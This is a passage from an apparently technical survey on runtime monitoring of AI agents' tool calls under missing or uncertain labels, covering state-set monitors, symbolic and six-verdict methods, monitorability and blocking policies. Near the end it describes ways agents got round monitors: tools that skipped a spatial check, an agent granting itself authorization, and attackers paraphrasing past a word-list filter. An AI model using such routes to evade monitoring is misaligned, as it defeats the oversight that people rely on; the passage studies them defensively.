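When each proposition in a rule has only one polarity, a method that takes less computation is available. The monitor runs two copies of the ordinary LTL3 machine, one on the worst completion and one on the best. If the rule is certain to hold under the worst completion, it is certain to hold under every completion, and if it is certain to be violated under the best, it is certain to be violated under every completion. For R2, the worst-completion copy goes to broken at call 2, while the best-completion copy stays in waiting and goes to done at call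 3. The monitor does two table lookups per call, however many labels are missing.

### Calls missing from the log

State sets can also handle calls that never reached the log. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) studies monitors that lose some events because a network drops them or the monitor skips them to save time. One of its rules says that a program stepping through a collection may not ask for the next item after updating the collection. If the log shows a start, two lost events, an update and a request for the next item, the lost events could have been any of four combinations. The last two events break the rule in every case, so the monitor can report a violation.

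When a call is missing, the monitor follows every transition from every state in its set. If three calls are missing, it does this three times. If it doesn't know how many are missing, it adds every state reachable through any number of calls. For R2, a gap before the approval leaves all three states possible, whether or not the number of missing calls is known.

The monitor reports a violation exactly when every possible original run breaks the rule, and Kushwaha and colleagues proved that no monitor of this kind can report more without sometimes raising a false alarm. They then measured how many violations the monitor still detects, using 26 rules for Java programs with up to five states each. For each rule, they generated 1,000 random traces at every length from 3 to 25 events, then removed stretches of events but kept a count of how many were missing.

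| | Rare, short gaps | Frequent, long gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a gap at each event | 10% | 30% |
| Average length of a gap | 3 events | 6 events |
| Events the monitor processed | 84.9% | 54.2% |
| Violations reported, depending on the rule | 60–94% | 15–69% |

There were no false alarms, and longer traces generally made violations easier to detect. These rates are probably a poor guide to how often the monitor would catch violations by agents. In the random traces every event was equally likely, so a program that broke a rule once would often break it again where the monitor could observe it. If an agent leaked one file during a gap and otherwise behaved well, the monitor would have no other violation to detect.

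Their monitor also needs fewer sets, at most 2^(n−1), because it reports only violations. For that purpose, a set that contains the broken state alongside other states is equivalent to the same set without the broken state, so the monitor can merge the two. For R2, it would treat "done or broken" the same as "done". A company that wants to know whether a customer's file may have leaked should keep those two sets separate.

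If the table of sets is still too large, Kushwaha and colleagues allow the monitor to replace a set with any larger set that contains it. The monitor then misses more violations but still raises no false alarms.

### Unknown labels that depend on each other

Separate labels cannot express some kinds of uncertainty. For example, a tool might write "account adjusted" to the log both when it deletes a customer record and when it issues a refund. After such a message, d and r are both unknown, but exactly one of them is true. If the company forbids an agent from doing either, the agent has broken the rule in both cases. With two separate U labels, however, the monitor also allows for the case in which neither happened, and returns "inconclusive".

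Both propositions appear only with negative polarity in this rule, so the earlier claim applies. But that claim treats every combination of missing values as possible, and here the best completion could not have occurred.

In *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, Taleb, Khoury and Hallé solve this by giving the monitor a set of possible letters at each call instead of a value for each proposition. They call the sequence of these sets a multi-trace. For the "account adjusted" message, the set would contain one letter with only d true and one with only r true. The monitor follows just these two letters, and both lead to a violation.

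Their monitor also stores the number of completions that lead to each state. If 6 completions lead to a state and 2 of the possible letters lead from there to a second state, the monitor adds 12 to the second state's count. After call 3 of the support agent's run, R2 has one completion in done and one in broken, so half of the completions violate the rule.

Taleb and colleagues use such fractions to indicate how likely each verdict is. This is justified only if all completions are equally likely. If the labeler assigns a probability of 0.3 to the recipient being outside, the probability of a violation is 0.3, and the fraction of one half is misleading. A company could multiply by the labeler's probabilities instead of counting letters, provided those probabilities are calibrated and independent from call to call. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, also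 review monitors that build a probabilistic model of the system and return the probability that it satisfied the rule.

The method is fast enough for practical use. In one test, Taleb and colleagues blanked out 5% of a log of 100,000 shopping-cart operations, which left it compatible with about 10^26,400 different traces. A monitor with 1,154 states still processed around 33,000 events per second, compared with 610,000 on the undamaged log. In the four scenarios for which they give speeds, monitoring became 2.4 to 34 times slower, although they describe the slowdown in their text as two to eight times. The processing time per event did not rise as the log grew longer, but it can double with each additional proposition.

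They also compared sets of letters with the coarser descriptions that earlier methods would have to use. In one scenario, a sensor reported temperatures to within two degrees, with one proposition for each degree. Sets of letters preserve the fact that exactly one temperature is correct, whereas separate unknown labels also allow none or several to be correct. The monitor using sets of letters correctly reported a violation in this scenario and one other, while the coarser version was inconclusive in both.

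In the third scenario, about a media player, the correct verdict was "inconclusive", and neither version produced a single verdict. Under the coarser description, over a million times as many completions ended in "violated" as in "inconclusive". Treating those counts as probabilities would have made a violation seem almost certain, though the full log did not show one.

### One missing fact behind several labels

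A multi-trace can link unknown labels within one call but not across calls. For example, a finished run might have two calls that each send a file to the same unidentified address. The labeler marks e as unknown both times, but the only missing fact is who owns the address. A rule might forbid mixing outside and inside recipients in one run, which in LTL is "G e or G not e".

| e at call 1 | e at call 2 | Possible? | Rule |
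|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | yes | satisfied |
| F | F | yes | satisfied |
| T | F | no | violated |
| F | T | no | violated |

The agent followed the rule whoever owns the address. A monitor that treats the labels as independent considers all four rows and returns "inconclusive". This approach is sound, because a definite verdict on all four rows would also be correct for the two possible ones, but it is less precise than it could be.

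R2 loses nothing this way. If the agent sends several files to the same unknown address, the worst completion makes e true every time, the best makes it false every time, and both are possible. A shared fact causes no loss if all the labels that depend on it belong to one proposition and the rule uses that proposition with one polarity.

Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, give each missing value a name and calculate with it. If x stands for "this address is outside the company", e equals x at both calls. The rule becomes "(x and x) or (not x and not x)", which is true whether x is true or false.

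In their own example, a monitor adds up the last three readings of a computer's load and reports a violation if the total exceeds 15. The first reading is missing but must be between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that stores only ranges has a total of 10 to 14 after three readings. At the fourth, it adds 7 and subtracts the range for the missing reading, which gives 12 to 20, so it can't reach a verdict. A symbolic monitor calls the missing reading x and has a total of x + 9 after three readings. At the fourth, it computes x + 9 + 7 − x, which is exactly 16, so it reports a violation.

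At each step, the symbolic monitor collects equations for the rule, the known inputs and any assumptions about the system. It then uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, to find out whether the rule could still be true and whether it could still be false. If only one is possible, the monitor returns it as the verdict.

The equations would accumulate over a long run, so the monitor has to simplify them. With true-or-false values, it lists the combinations that the current values can take and discards the equations that produced them. For example, if two values are both unknown but always opposite, it stores them as v and "not v". A fixed number of values has a fixed number of combinations, so memory use does not grow with the run, and Kallwies and colleagues prove that the monitor loses no precision. The same holds for linear equations between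 numbers. When a rule mixes numbers with true-or-false conditions, no simplification can always keep both full precision and constant memory, so the monitor stores only ranges for some values.

Kallwies and colleagues tested their symbolic monitor on a recording of 14 heartbeats, with 2,700 measurements. When they deleted stretches of 5 to 20 measurements, a monitor that stored ranges stopped giving definite results at the first gap and never resumed. The symbolic monitor gave uncertain results near the gaps and then returned to definite ones. In a second test, on data from real car journeys, the two methods reached the same final verdicts when measurements were merely imprecise. When measurements were missing, neither method could reach a verdict from the remaining data alone. Adding the assumption that speed and altitude change little from one moment to the next allowed the symbolic monitor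 to confirm that a journey was a valid emissions test with up to 4% of the inputs missing. Each event took an average of 25 milliseconds to process in the car test and 97 in the heartbeat test, which is slow for runtime verification but fast compared with a call to a language model.

Assumptions can also rule out continuations. *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification* (Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues, 2024) describes a cleaning robot that must not let its battery fall below 5% away from its charging station. Every move to another room uses 3%. If the robot is two rooms away with less than 8% left, the monitor can report the violation before it happens, because no route avoids it. Similarly, a company could build into its monitor the assumption that an agent without access to the deletion tool will never delete a record.

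The constant-memory result covers only assumptions that reach back a fixed number of steps, but two calls to the same address may be hundreds of calls apart. The monitor can handle this by carrying x forward unchanged from call to call and setting e equal to x whenever the agent uses that address. It needs a separate x for each unidentified address, and each new one can double the number of combinations to store.

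Linking labels can also make definite verdicts wrong, a risk that treating labels independently avoids. If the monitor wrongly assumes that two addresses have the same owner, it discards possible completions. Linking identical addresses is reasonably safe if ownership does not change during the run, but linking addresses that only share a domain is not, since one could belong to an employee and the other to a contractor.

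## Separating an unfinished run from an unreadable call

R2 is inconclusive after every call of the original run, but the reason changes. After call 1, its machine is in waiting and every label is known. The agent may still get an approval or send a file too early, so the verdict can still become "satisfied" or "violated". After call 2, the machine is in waiting or broken. Another file sent outside without approval would make the violation certain, but no later call can produce "satisfied", because the machine cannot leave broken. After call 3, the machine is in done or broken, and it cannot leave either state, so no later call can change the verdict.

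A company that gets the same symbol in all three cases cannot choose a sensible response. If it waits for a definite verdict, it will wait forever after call 3. If it investigates every inconclusive verdict, it will start after call 1, when there is nothing to find. The agent's further actions reduce doubt about the future, but only better evidence about a past call can resolve doubt about its label.

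*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) treats doubt about what has happened and doubt about what comes next as independent. Its logic describes each moment by a finite record of the past and an infinite future. Noise alters only the record, and the operator for "certain whatever comes next" ranges only over futures. The paper proves that considering all possible records first gives the same answer as considering all possible futures first. Tracking a set of states separates the two doubts in the same way, since the set covers the possible labels and each state's verdict covers the possible futures.

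In practice, the distinction between an unfinished run and an unreadable call is not quite as sharp. A later call can override a missing label, as call 4 does in the version of the run without an approval. Some doubts about a past call also clear up with time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a verifier that checks whether a tool call had its intended effect and returns true, false or unknown. It needs the third value because a database may take a while to show a change. The verifier can then query the database again until the state settles, which is safe because these queries only read data. The agent doesn't have to make another call in the meantime, because the verifier is waiting only for the database.

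### Six verdicts from three automata

Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, build the distinction into the verdicts themselves. They extend the LTL3 construction so that an absent proposition no longer counts as false:

1. Move every "not" in the rule inward until it stands directly before a proposition.
2. Split each proposition p into "p known true" and "p known false". Replace p by the first and "not p" by the second. If the label is unknown, neither holds.
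3. Do the same with the negation of the rule.
4. Write a third formula that holds when neither of the first two does. It describes the runs on which the rule is undefined.
5. Turn each of the three formulas into an automaton for finite traces, as for LTL3. Each one accepts the trace so far if some continuation satisfies its formula.
6. Run the three side by side and read the verdict from which of them still accept.

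LTL3 needs only two automata, because a run that fails a rule satisfies its negation. With split propositions, a run can fail both.

For R2, the first formula is "(e known false) W (a known true)", and the second is "(a known false) until (e known true and a known false)". At call 2, the labeler has no value for e, and a is known false. The first formula fails permanently because the call is not known to be harmless and is not an approval. The second can still become true because a later call might send a file outside before anyone approves. At call 3, a is known true, so the second formula also fails, and only the third automaton still accepts.

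| Can end satisfied | Can end violated | Can end undefined | Verdict | R2's state set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | satisfied | done |
| no | yes | no | violated | broken |
| yes | yes | yes | open | waiting |
| no | yes | yes | never satisfied | waiting or broken |
| yes | no | yes | never violated | waiting or done |
| no | no | yes | undefined | done or broken |

The verdicts after calls 1, 2 and 3 are "open", "never satisfied" and "undefined". If the labeler could not tell whether a message was an approval, and no file had gone outside yet, the verdict would be "never violated". A set with all three states is also "undefined", because it contains both done and broken.

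Two combinations are missing from the table because they cannot occur. At least one automaton must accept, since every run is satisfied, violated or undefined. And if a run could still end satisfied and could still end violated, it could also end undefined, because every later call might be unreadable.

"Never satisfied" is easy to misread because it holds only "from the monitor's point of view", as Ferrando and Malvone add. If the company owns the address in call 2, the agent satisfies R2 at call 3, but the monitor cannot confirm it. "Cannot be confirmed" would be a safer wording for staff.

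These verdicts also distinguish cases that LTL3 treats alike. On R1, LTL3 stays inconclusive as long as nobody deletes anything. The six-verdict monitor returns "open" while every d is known, because an infinite run without deletions would satisfy R1. A single unknown d changes the verdict to "never satisfied".

### What a definite verdict guarantees

Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", an ordinary monitor with full information would return the same verdict. Like TRAC's soundness theorem, the result assumes that every "known true" or "known false" label in the visible trace is correct for the real trace. Splitting the propositions leaves the structure of the rule unchanged, so if the visible trace satisfies the rewritten rule, the real trace satisfies the original.

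The converse fails. If the company owns the address, full information gives "satisfied" at call 3, while the six-verdict monitor returns "undefined".

The rewritten rule can also fail when every way of filling in the unknown values gives the same answer, as with "eventually p, or always not p". If p is unknown at the first call, the monitor returns "never violated", although the exact verdict is "satisfied". This happens because the rewritten rule requires either a call where p is known to be true or a run where p is known to be false throughout, and the unreadable call might prevent both. The strong Kleene tables lose precision on this rule in the same way, but state sets do not.

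### A monitor that chooses what to observe

In the case study, a simulated rover inspects three barrels of nuclear waste with a camera and a radiation sensor. The monitor sometimes cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or alpha, beta and gamma radiation from one another. Ferrando and Malvone group the propositions that the monitor cannot distinguish. A group is true if all its members are true, false if all are false, and unknown otherwise, so the group for cuts and rust is unknown when a barrel has a cut but no rust.

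In the test run, the rover finds a cut and gamma radiation at the first barrel, moves to the second, finds both again and heads back to base. An ordinary monitor receives neither the cuts nor the radiation and treats them as false. It then makes two mistakes:

- One rule says that at some point the rover inspects a barrel, finds no cut and goes on to the next. The ordinary monitor returns "satisfied", though both barrels were cut.
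- Another says that the rover never heads back to base without gamma radiation. The ordinary monitor returns "violated", though there was gamma radiation.

The six-verdict monitor returns "never violated" for the first rule and "never satisfied" for the second. Neither verdict is definite, but each is a reason to take another picture or reading instead of acting on a false result.

The paper then lets the monitor use a limited budget to tell the members of a group apart, which is what "rational" means in its title. Each group has a score based on how prominently its members appear in the rule, and an algorithm picks the best groups to separate within the budget. Separating cuts from rust uses 2 units of the budget, and separating the types of radiation uses 3. For the rule "at some point there is a cut and a warning follows at the next step", the first group scores 0.7 and the second 0. With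 a budget of 2, the monitor separates cuts from rust and correctly returns "satisfied".

A "reactive" version chooses again at regular intervals which groups to separate. One test used a rule that is satisfied if either no cut ever appears at the step after a barrel inspection or no gamma radiation ever appears at a barrel. To report a violation, the monitor has to rule out both alternatives. Separating the radiation and cut groups at the same time requires 5 units, and the limit was 3. The monitor separated the types of radiation for two steps and ruled out the second alternative, then switched to cuts and ruled out the first. In the opposite order, it would have missed the violation. The two groups had equal scores, and the monitor began with radiation only because it breaks ties in favor of the larger group.

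A larger test suggests that the scores matter little on average. Ferrando and Malvone ran 10,000 random rules on 100 random traces each. Compared with a baseline that gave no proposition special weight, their scoring method reduced undefined verdicts from 3.0% to 1.7%. Definite verdicts rose only from 45.1% to 45.3%, and most of the rest were open. As Ferrando and Malvone acknowledge, results from random rules are weak evidence about a particular company's rules.

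For an agent, the equivalent of separating a group is a lookup that takes a lot of work, such as asking who owns an address. The current state of the rule's machine is probably a better guide to whether the lookup is worth doing than the rule's wording. The recipient of a file matters while R2 is in waiting, but not once R2 is in done. An agent's monitor also has an advantage over the rover's, because the address in call 2 stays in the log and someone can look it up later.

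### Reporting the cause beside the verdict

The six verdicts describe what can still happen, but not which call caused the doubt. A monitor could instead report the truth status and the cause of any doubt as a pair. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that attaches the grounds for each decision to the verdict. It uses the four values of RV-LTL so that a component whose output is only a guess cannot produce a definite refusal, and each refusal includes the rule and evidence behind it.

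One of their examples shows why the grounds are useful. An agent that plans medical evacuations requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then changes the cargo list, where only a free-text note mentions ammunition, and tries to cross the line. Each call is acceptable alone, but an aircraft with that marking may not carry ammunition. The monitor refuses the last call because of the earlier ones, so a reviewer who received only the verdict "violated" would have to search for the earlier calls.

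A monitor that tracks sets of possible states can report both kinds of doubt with little extra work. The run's future is in doubt if any state in the set is inconclusive, and a label is in doubt if the set has more than one state.

| After call | R2's state set | Six-verdict monitor | Truth status and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waiting | open | inconclusive: run unfinished |
| 2 | waiting or broken | never satisfied | inconclusive: run unfinished, e unknown at call 2 |
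| 3 to 6 | done or broken | undefined | inconclusive: e unknown at call 2 |

The monitor stores with each state the condition under which the machine would be in that state, so that it can name the responsible calls. After call 3, R2 is in done if e was false at call 2 and in broken if it was true. Suppose the agent had sent a second file to another unclear address before the approval. R2 would then be in done if both addresses belonged to the company and in broken otherwise. A reviewer might check the more suspicious address first, because a single address outside the company would prove a violation, while clearing the agent would require checking both. A call with an unclear recipient after the approval would not be listed as responsible.

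The pair does not distinguish "waiting or broken" from "waiting or done". Both combine an unfinished run with a missing label, but without a better label, the only definite verdict the first can reach is violated, and the second can reach only satisfied. The monitor should therefore also report which definite verdicts are still possible.

Another option is to report the set of ordinary verdicts that the missing labels allow. Taleb and colleagues found in their survey that some methods return such sets and others return a probability or a single verdict. For R2, the sets would be "inconclusive" after call 1, "inconclusive or violated" after call 2 and "satisfied or violated" after call 3. These sets distinguish the three cases in words that staff already know, but they still don't identify the unreadable call.

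All of these designs use few computing resources for a short rule. R2's LTL3 machine has three states, a minimized six-verdict machine has six, and a table of all state sets has seven. For longer rules, the time to build Ferrando and Malvone's monitor grew exponentially with the length of the rule, while the time to process each event stayed constant. The pair needs no states beyond those in the sets, but the list of responsible labels can grow with every unreadable call, so a company with long runs may have to limit the list's length.

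### When missing labels make a rule unmonitorable

When every label is known, R1 and R2 are monitorable, meaning that any trace can be continued in a way that leads to a definite verdict. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) extend this notion to an observer who sees only part of each event. A rule is then monitorable if any sequence of observations can be continued in a way that leads to a definite verdict.

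R2 fails this test if the labeler may abstain on e, because an unclear recipient followed by an approval leads to "done or broken". R1 still passes, because a clearly labeled deletion would settle the rule no matter how many d labels are missing.

How much a rule's monitor can still report depends on which labels are missing. The table shows the verdicts R2's monitor can ever report if one kind of label is always unreadable.

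| What the labeler can read | Can report "satisfied" | Can report "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| recipients and approvals | yes | yes |
| approvals, but never the recipient of a file | yes, if approval comes first | no |
| recipients, but never approvals | no | no |

In the second row, the monitor appears to work because it still returns "satisfied" on careful runs, but it cannot report any violations. Such a rule is still weakly monitorable, which *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) defines as having at least one trace from which a definite verdict is possible. In the third row, which would apply if people approved transfers by phone, R2 is not even weakly monitorable.

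Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, describe a similar loss for a program whose processes share resources. A process locks a resource before using it and frees it afterward. The monitor starts while the program is already running and must determine which process holds which resource. If the first event on a resource is "free", some process held it at the start, and if it is "lock", no process did. A monitor that doesn't receive "free" events can therefore never confirm that a resource was held at the start, and one that doesn't receive "lock" events can never confirm that it was available. A monitor that receives neither cannot rule out any answer, however long it runs.

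Assumptions about the system can let a monitor settle some cases it otherwise could not. Even a monitor that receives every event might wait forever for a process that never frees its resource. If every process eventually frees what it locks, the monitor will eventually identify every resource held at the start. If every available resource is also eventually locked, the monitor will identify the ones that were free at the start too.

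*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the monitor cannot observe one of the events. The rule requires event A within the first 10 time units and forbids event B, the unobservable one, during the first 20. Without further information, even an observation that lasts until time 30 is inconclusive. The example then adds the assumption that B never happens in the first time unit or within 10 units after an A. If A happens at time 0, again between 6 and 7, and again between 15 and 16, the periods without B cover the first 20 units, and the monitor can return "satisfied" at time 16.

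For R2, the company might assume that its mail server rejects outside recipients until a person approves. The file in call 2 could then only have gone to an inside address, and R2 would be satisfied at call 3. That verdict could be wrong if the server's filter is broken. Cimatti and colleagues include a fourth verdict, "out of model", for records that contradict the assumption, but a leak to an address that nobody can identify would not trigger it, because the contradiction would not be visible in the record.

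Errors that leave no mark are harder to deal with than unknown labels. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct even when the record has been altered on its way to the monitor (*What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*). If labels can be wrong, "violated" on R1 is not trustworthy in this sense, because one false d is enough to produce it. A limit on the number of errors helps. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if at most m positions in the record are wrong, a monitor must count k + m occurrences of an event to be certain that at least k occurred. So with at most one error, two reported deletions prove that the agent broke R1, but one does not prove it.

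Later events can also reveal an earlier hidden one. In one of Bollig's examples, an observer cannot detect an error directly, but a visible recovery signal always follows two steps later. In another, runs with and without the error look identical forever. A delivery receipt that names the recipient's organization would make call 2 like the first example, provided the monitor reads receipts.

Bollig also proves that a computer can decide whether a rule is monitorable for a given observer and a given model of the system. For rules like the company's, the check searches the table of state sets for a reachable set from which no definite verdict can follow. The company can run this check before deployment, once for each label it expects to be missing, and collect better evidence where a missing label would make a rule unmonitorable.

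## What the agent may do after an inconclusive verdict

When a monitor checks each call before it runs, the blocking policy determines the response to its verdict. The policy can let the call run, refuse it, hold it while a better labeler examines it, or ask a person.

### Checking before the call runs

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes pre-action denial, which prevents a call from running, from post-action denial, which lets it run but withholds the result from the agent. Only pre-action denial works for an irreversible call. If the monitor denies call 2 after it runs, it can keep the delivery receipt from the agent, but the call has already sent the customer's file. Post-action denial has some use for calls that only read data. After call 1, it could keep the account's details out of the model's input.

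*Soteria* (2026) describes a typical check. Its monitor adds the proposed call and its arguments to the trace of calls that have already run, then tests the rules on this longer trace. If the new call would violate a rule, the monitor blocks it. After a permitted call has run, the monitor compares the result with what the tool is supposed to return and aborts the run if they don't match.

A check made before a tool call runs has less evidence than one made afterward, because the tool has not returned anything yet. For instance, a labeler may be unable to determine whether a search of the company's files will return customer data. A gatekeeper is therefore likely to get more unknown labels than an auditor that uses the same labeler.

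Holding or refusing a call keeps the uncertainty out of the trace. If the gatekeeper holds call 2, no file has been sent, so R2's machine is certainly still in the "waiting" state. Its state becomes uncertain, either "waiting" or "broken", only if the call runs.

### Which doubts should stop a call

The simplest cautious policy is to refuse every call that leaves a rule inconclusive. Under R3, that policy would stop any agent at its first call, because R3 is inconclusive after every finite trace. R1 would have the same effect, since no finite run can satisfy it.

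RV-LTL's finer verdicts don't solve the problem. A policy that refused any call that made R3 presumably violated would refuse call 5, because a refund has no log entry when the agent issues it. The agent could then issue refunds only with a tool that logged them in the same call.

The policy therefore has to separate doubt about labels from doubt about the future. One way is to use the set of possible monitor states. For every state in the set that is not already a violation, the monitor follows the proposed call under every value that its unknown labels allow:

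- If none of these steps leads to a violation, the call runs.
- If all of them do, the monitor refuses the call.
- If only some do, the monitor holds the call or asks a person.

In the support agent's run, this policy pauses call 2 and lets the others run. Suppose the company had instead let call 2 run without identifying the recipient, leaving R2 in "waiting or broken". If the agent next read an account, the monitor would allow it, because the read adds no new way to break the rule and refusing it would not undo sending the file. If the agent next sent a file to a known outsider without approval, the monitor would refuse, because even if R2 were still waiting, that call would move it to broken.

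Once a violation is certain, no states without a violation remain to test, so the policy needs a separate instruction for that case, such as ending the run. R3 also needs separate treatment. For example, MENTOR blocks the call that ends the run.

### When a label is worth paying for

Holding a call delays the agent, and a better labeler or a person costs money. A query is worthwhile only if the answer can change the monitor's state. To find out, the monitor follows the call from each possible state twice, once with the label true and once with it false. It requests the label only if the two values lead to different states from at least one starting point. For R2, with no approval in the call itself, the results are:

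| Current state | If e is true | If e is false | Query e? |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | broken | waiting | yes |
| done | done | done | no |
| broken | broken | broken | no |

At call 2 the machine is in the waiting state, so the recipient's identity is worth a query. By call 4 the machine has reached done or broken and cannot leave either state, so the recipient's identity is no longer worth a query. Under R1, by contrast, every unknown d is worth a query until the agent breaks the rule.

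If both e and a are unknown while R2 is in the waiting state, the monitor should query a, the approval, first. If a is true, the machine goes to done and e no longer matters. If the monitor queries e first, it always needs a second query, because the approval affects the next state for both inside and outside recipients.

To check whether a missing label matters, the monitor should compare the results of the label's two possible values separately for each state the monitor could be in. If it only compares the combined sets of results, they can be identical even when the label matters. Suppose a rule requires an agent's first two files to go either both outside the company or both inside, and neither recipient is known. After the second file, the set of possible verdicts is "satisfied or violated" whichever value the second label has, even though the two labels together would settle the verdict.

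The test's result also depends on the machine. R3's LTL3 machine has one state, so the test never calls for a query. With the RV-LTL machine, the test calls for a query about an unclear refund unless an earlier refund still has no log entry.

*Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) studies the same problem for monitors that skip events to save time. The monitor must still reach a definite verdict as often as one that observes everything. The paper models the program as a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities and emits an event at each move. When every event reveals the program's current state, a nearly optimal strategy is to keep skipping until one more skip would make the verdict uncertain. A computer can find this strategy efficiently without knowing the exact probabilities. On 11 popular Java projects, the strategy halved the number of observations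 on average.

This result does not carry over directly to agents, because an agent's tool calls don't reveal the state of its model. For programs with hidden states, Grigore and Kiefer proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a monitor could stay below a given average number of observations. Putting off observations also suits a monitor that only reports violations, but a gatekeeper must label the call before it runs.

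### Labels that arrive late

A company may let a call run and look up the missing label afterward, for instance when a mistake would be easy to correct. The monitor can use the late label if it has stored which state each possible label led to. Suppose the label for call 2 arrives after call 5. If the address belongs to the company, the monitor discards the state "broken" and returns "satisfied". Otherwise it discards the state "done" and returns "violated".

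The monitor can cancel the lookup if both values lead to the same state. For example, if nobody approves, call 4 breaks R2 with either value. The company may still want to know who received the first file, however.

When several questions are unanswered, the number of combinations a monitor has to store can multiply. If it runs short of memory, it can keep the log instead and recompute from the unlabeled call onward. This takes very little time for a few hundred tool calls.

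Basin and colleagues proved that if no message is lost and every delay is finite, their monitor eventually reports every violation. An address lookup that always succeeds eventually would therefore only delay detection, but if the call is irreversible, the report may come too late to help. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, treat any attempt to compensate for an action as a new action that leaves the original in the record. Asking an outsider to delete a customer's file would be one such attempt, and the outsider could ignore the request.

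### Three monitors and a choice of what to block

The study by Kekatos and colleagues, which includes the medical evacuation agent described earlier, compares two blocking policies directly. Their system has three monitors that read the same record of calls:

- A spatial monitor checks where aircraft may fly and which computers a patient's record may reach.
- A temporal monitor checks order and deadlines, for instance whether somebody authorized the release of a record beforehand.
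- A text monitor searches free text, such as cargo notes, for signs of patient details or military supplies.

Each of the three monitors returns one of four verdicts, which from best to worst are satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The system acts on the worst verdict returned. The names come from RV-LTL, which uses "presumably" when a run is unfinished, but here the word means that the evidence is heuristic. The two meanings don't conflict because every rule in the study concerns only the past or the present. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about the future, such as R3, would require a verdict with separate parts for truth and confidence.

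The only heuristic evidence comes from the text monitor, which matches text against a fixed list of words. Nobody trained or calibrated this monitor, so a presumptive verdict has no known error rate. A word match alone cannot produce the verdict "violated", but the system's rule for missing facts is less conservative. If a record has no known location, any spatial condition about it counts as false.

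A configurable blocking set lists the verdicts that stop a call. By default it contains only "violated", and a presumed violation goes to a human operator. The precautionary setting also refuses presumed violations. To evaluate a call, the system applies the call's effects to a copy of its model of the world and runs the monitors on that copy. It makes the actual change only if the policy allows the call. If the model is accurate, this trial run supplies some of the evidence that an advance check would otherwise lack.

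The main test used nine attacks and nine benign runs. For comparison, it included a guardrail that judged each call without any history.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Benign runs with a refused call |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| Any two monitors | 33–56% | 0% |
| All three, refusing only violations | 11% | 0% |
| All three, refusing presumed violations too | 0% | 0% |
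| Guardrail without history | 67% | 33% |

The difference between 11% and 0% is a single attack. In that attack, only the word list identified a record as containing patient details. The default policy sent the call to the operator, which counts as a success for the attacker in these figures. If the operator had refused the call, the default policy's rate would also have been 0%.

With so few attacks, the true rates could be very different. The 95% confidence interval is 0% to 29.9% for zero successes in nine and 2% to 43.5% for one in nine, so the two intervals overlap widely. A parallel set of runs in military logistics gave identical percentages, but it adds no independent evidence about the rates because Kekatos and colleagues modeled each of its attacks on one from the evacuation set.

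The evaluation also used 400 generated scenarios for each of the two domains, with random distances, timings, data channels and wording. Together, the three monitors missed no attacks and refused no benign runs, with confidence intervals for the error rates extending up to 1.8% and 2.0%. Because the scenarios were variations on seven known types of attack, the results provide little evidence about new types. The scenarios also exposed a bug that had not appeared in the handwritten runs. At first, the system refused all 33 benign runs in which the agent opened a permitted data channel, because two parts of the program looked up the same authorization under different names.

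The lack of false positives is weak evidence that refusing presumed violations won't block harmless calls, because the same people wrote the heuristic's word list and designed the benign runs. An attacker could also avoid the listed words by paraphrasing. A language-model labeler might catch the paraphrase but flag more harmless calls.

### What refusals cost the agent

Kekatos and colleagues measured the effect of refusals using a scripted planner designed to deliver a patient's record quickly, without accounting for the release rules. The planner broke a rule in 77% of 400 missions without monitors and in none with them, but the monitors reduced the share of missions in which it delivered the record from 100% to 85%.

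The monitors refused at least one call in 308 missions, and 248 of those still ended in a permitted delivery. The planner could recover because each refusal included the reason for it. If the destination was the problem, the planner tried another facility, and if an authorization was missing, it requested one. Recovery took a median of two extra tool calls. In the remaining 60 missions, no permitted facility was within reach. The experiment doesn't help to choose between the two blocking sets, because no presumptive verdict arose in it.

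A smaller test used Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, as the planner. In missions without an attack, the monitors refused an average of 4.6 calls each, although the model could try again after a refusal. The test had only 12 missions per condition, but it suggests that counting refused benign runs can understate how much monitors disrupt a live agent.

Kekatos and colleagues also found ways around their monitors. Three tools could place a record somewhere without passing the spatial check, and the agent could grant itself an authorization and then use it. They fixed the self-authorization problem by accepting authorizations only from someone other than the agent. R2 needs the same condition, because otherwise an agent that cannot get a person's approval could record that approval itself.

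### Fail-closed and fail-open

A blocking policy must also cover the case where no verdict arrives because the monitor has crashed or cannot reach its database. A fail-closed system then refuses the call, and a fail-open system lets it run. A labeler timeout need not trigger either response, because the monitor can record U and continue.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. Oathpost writes each decision to a database before it answers. If the write fails, it returns an error, and software on the agent's side applies the fail mode set for the agent's role. The closed mode refuses the call, while the open mode lets it run and records that no decision was available. The documentation recommends the closed mode wherever an organization wants to enforce its rules, but the default is open.

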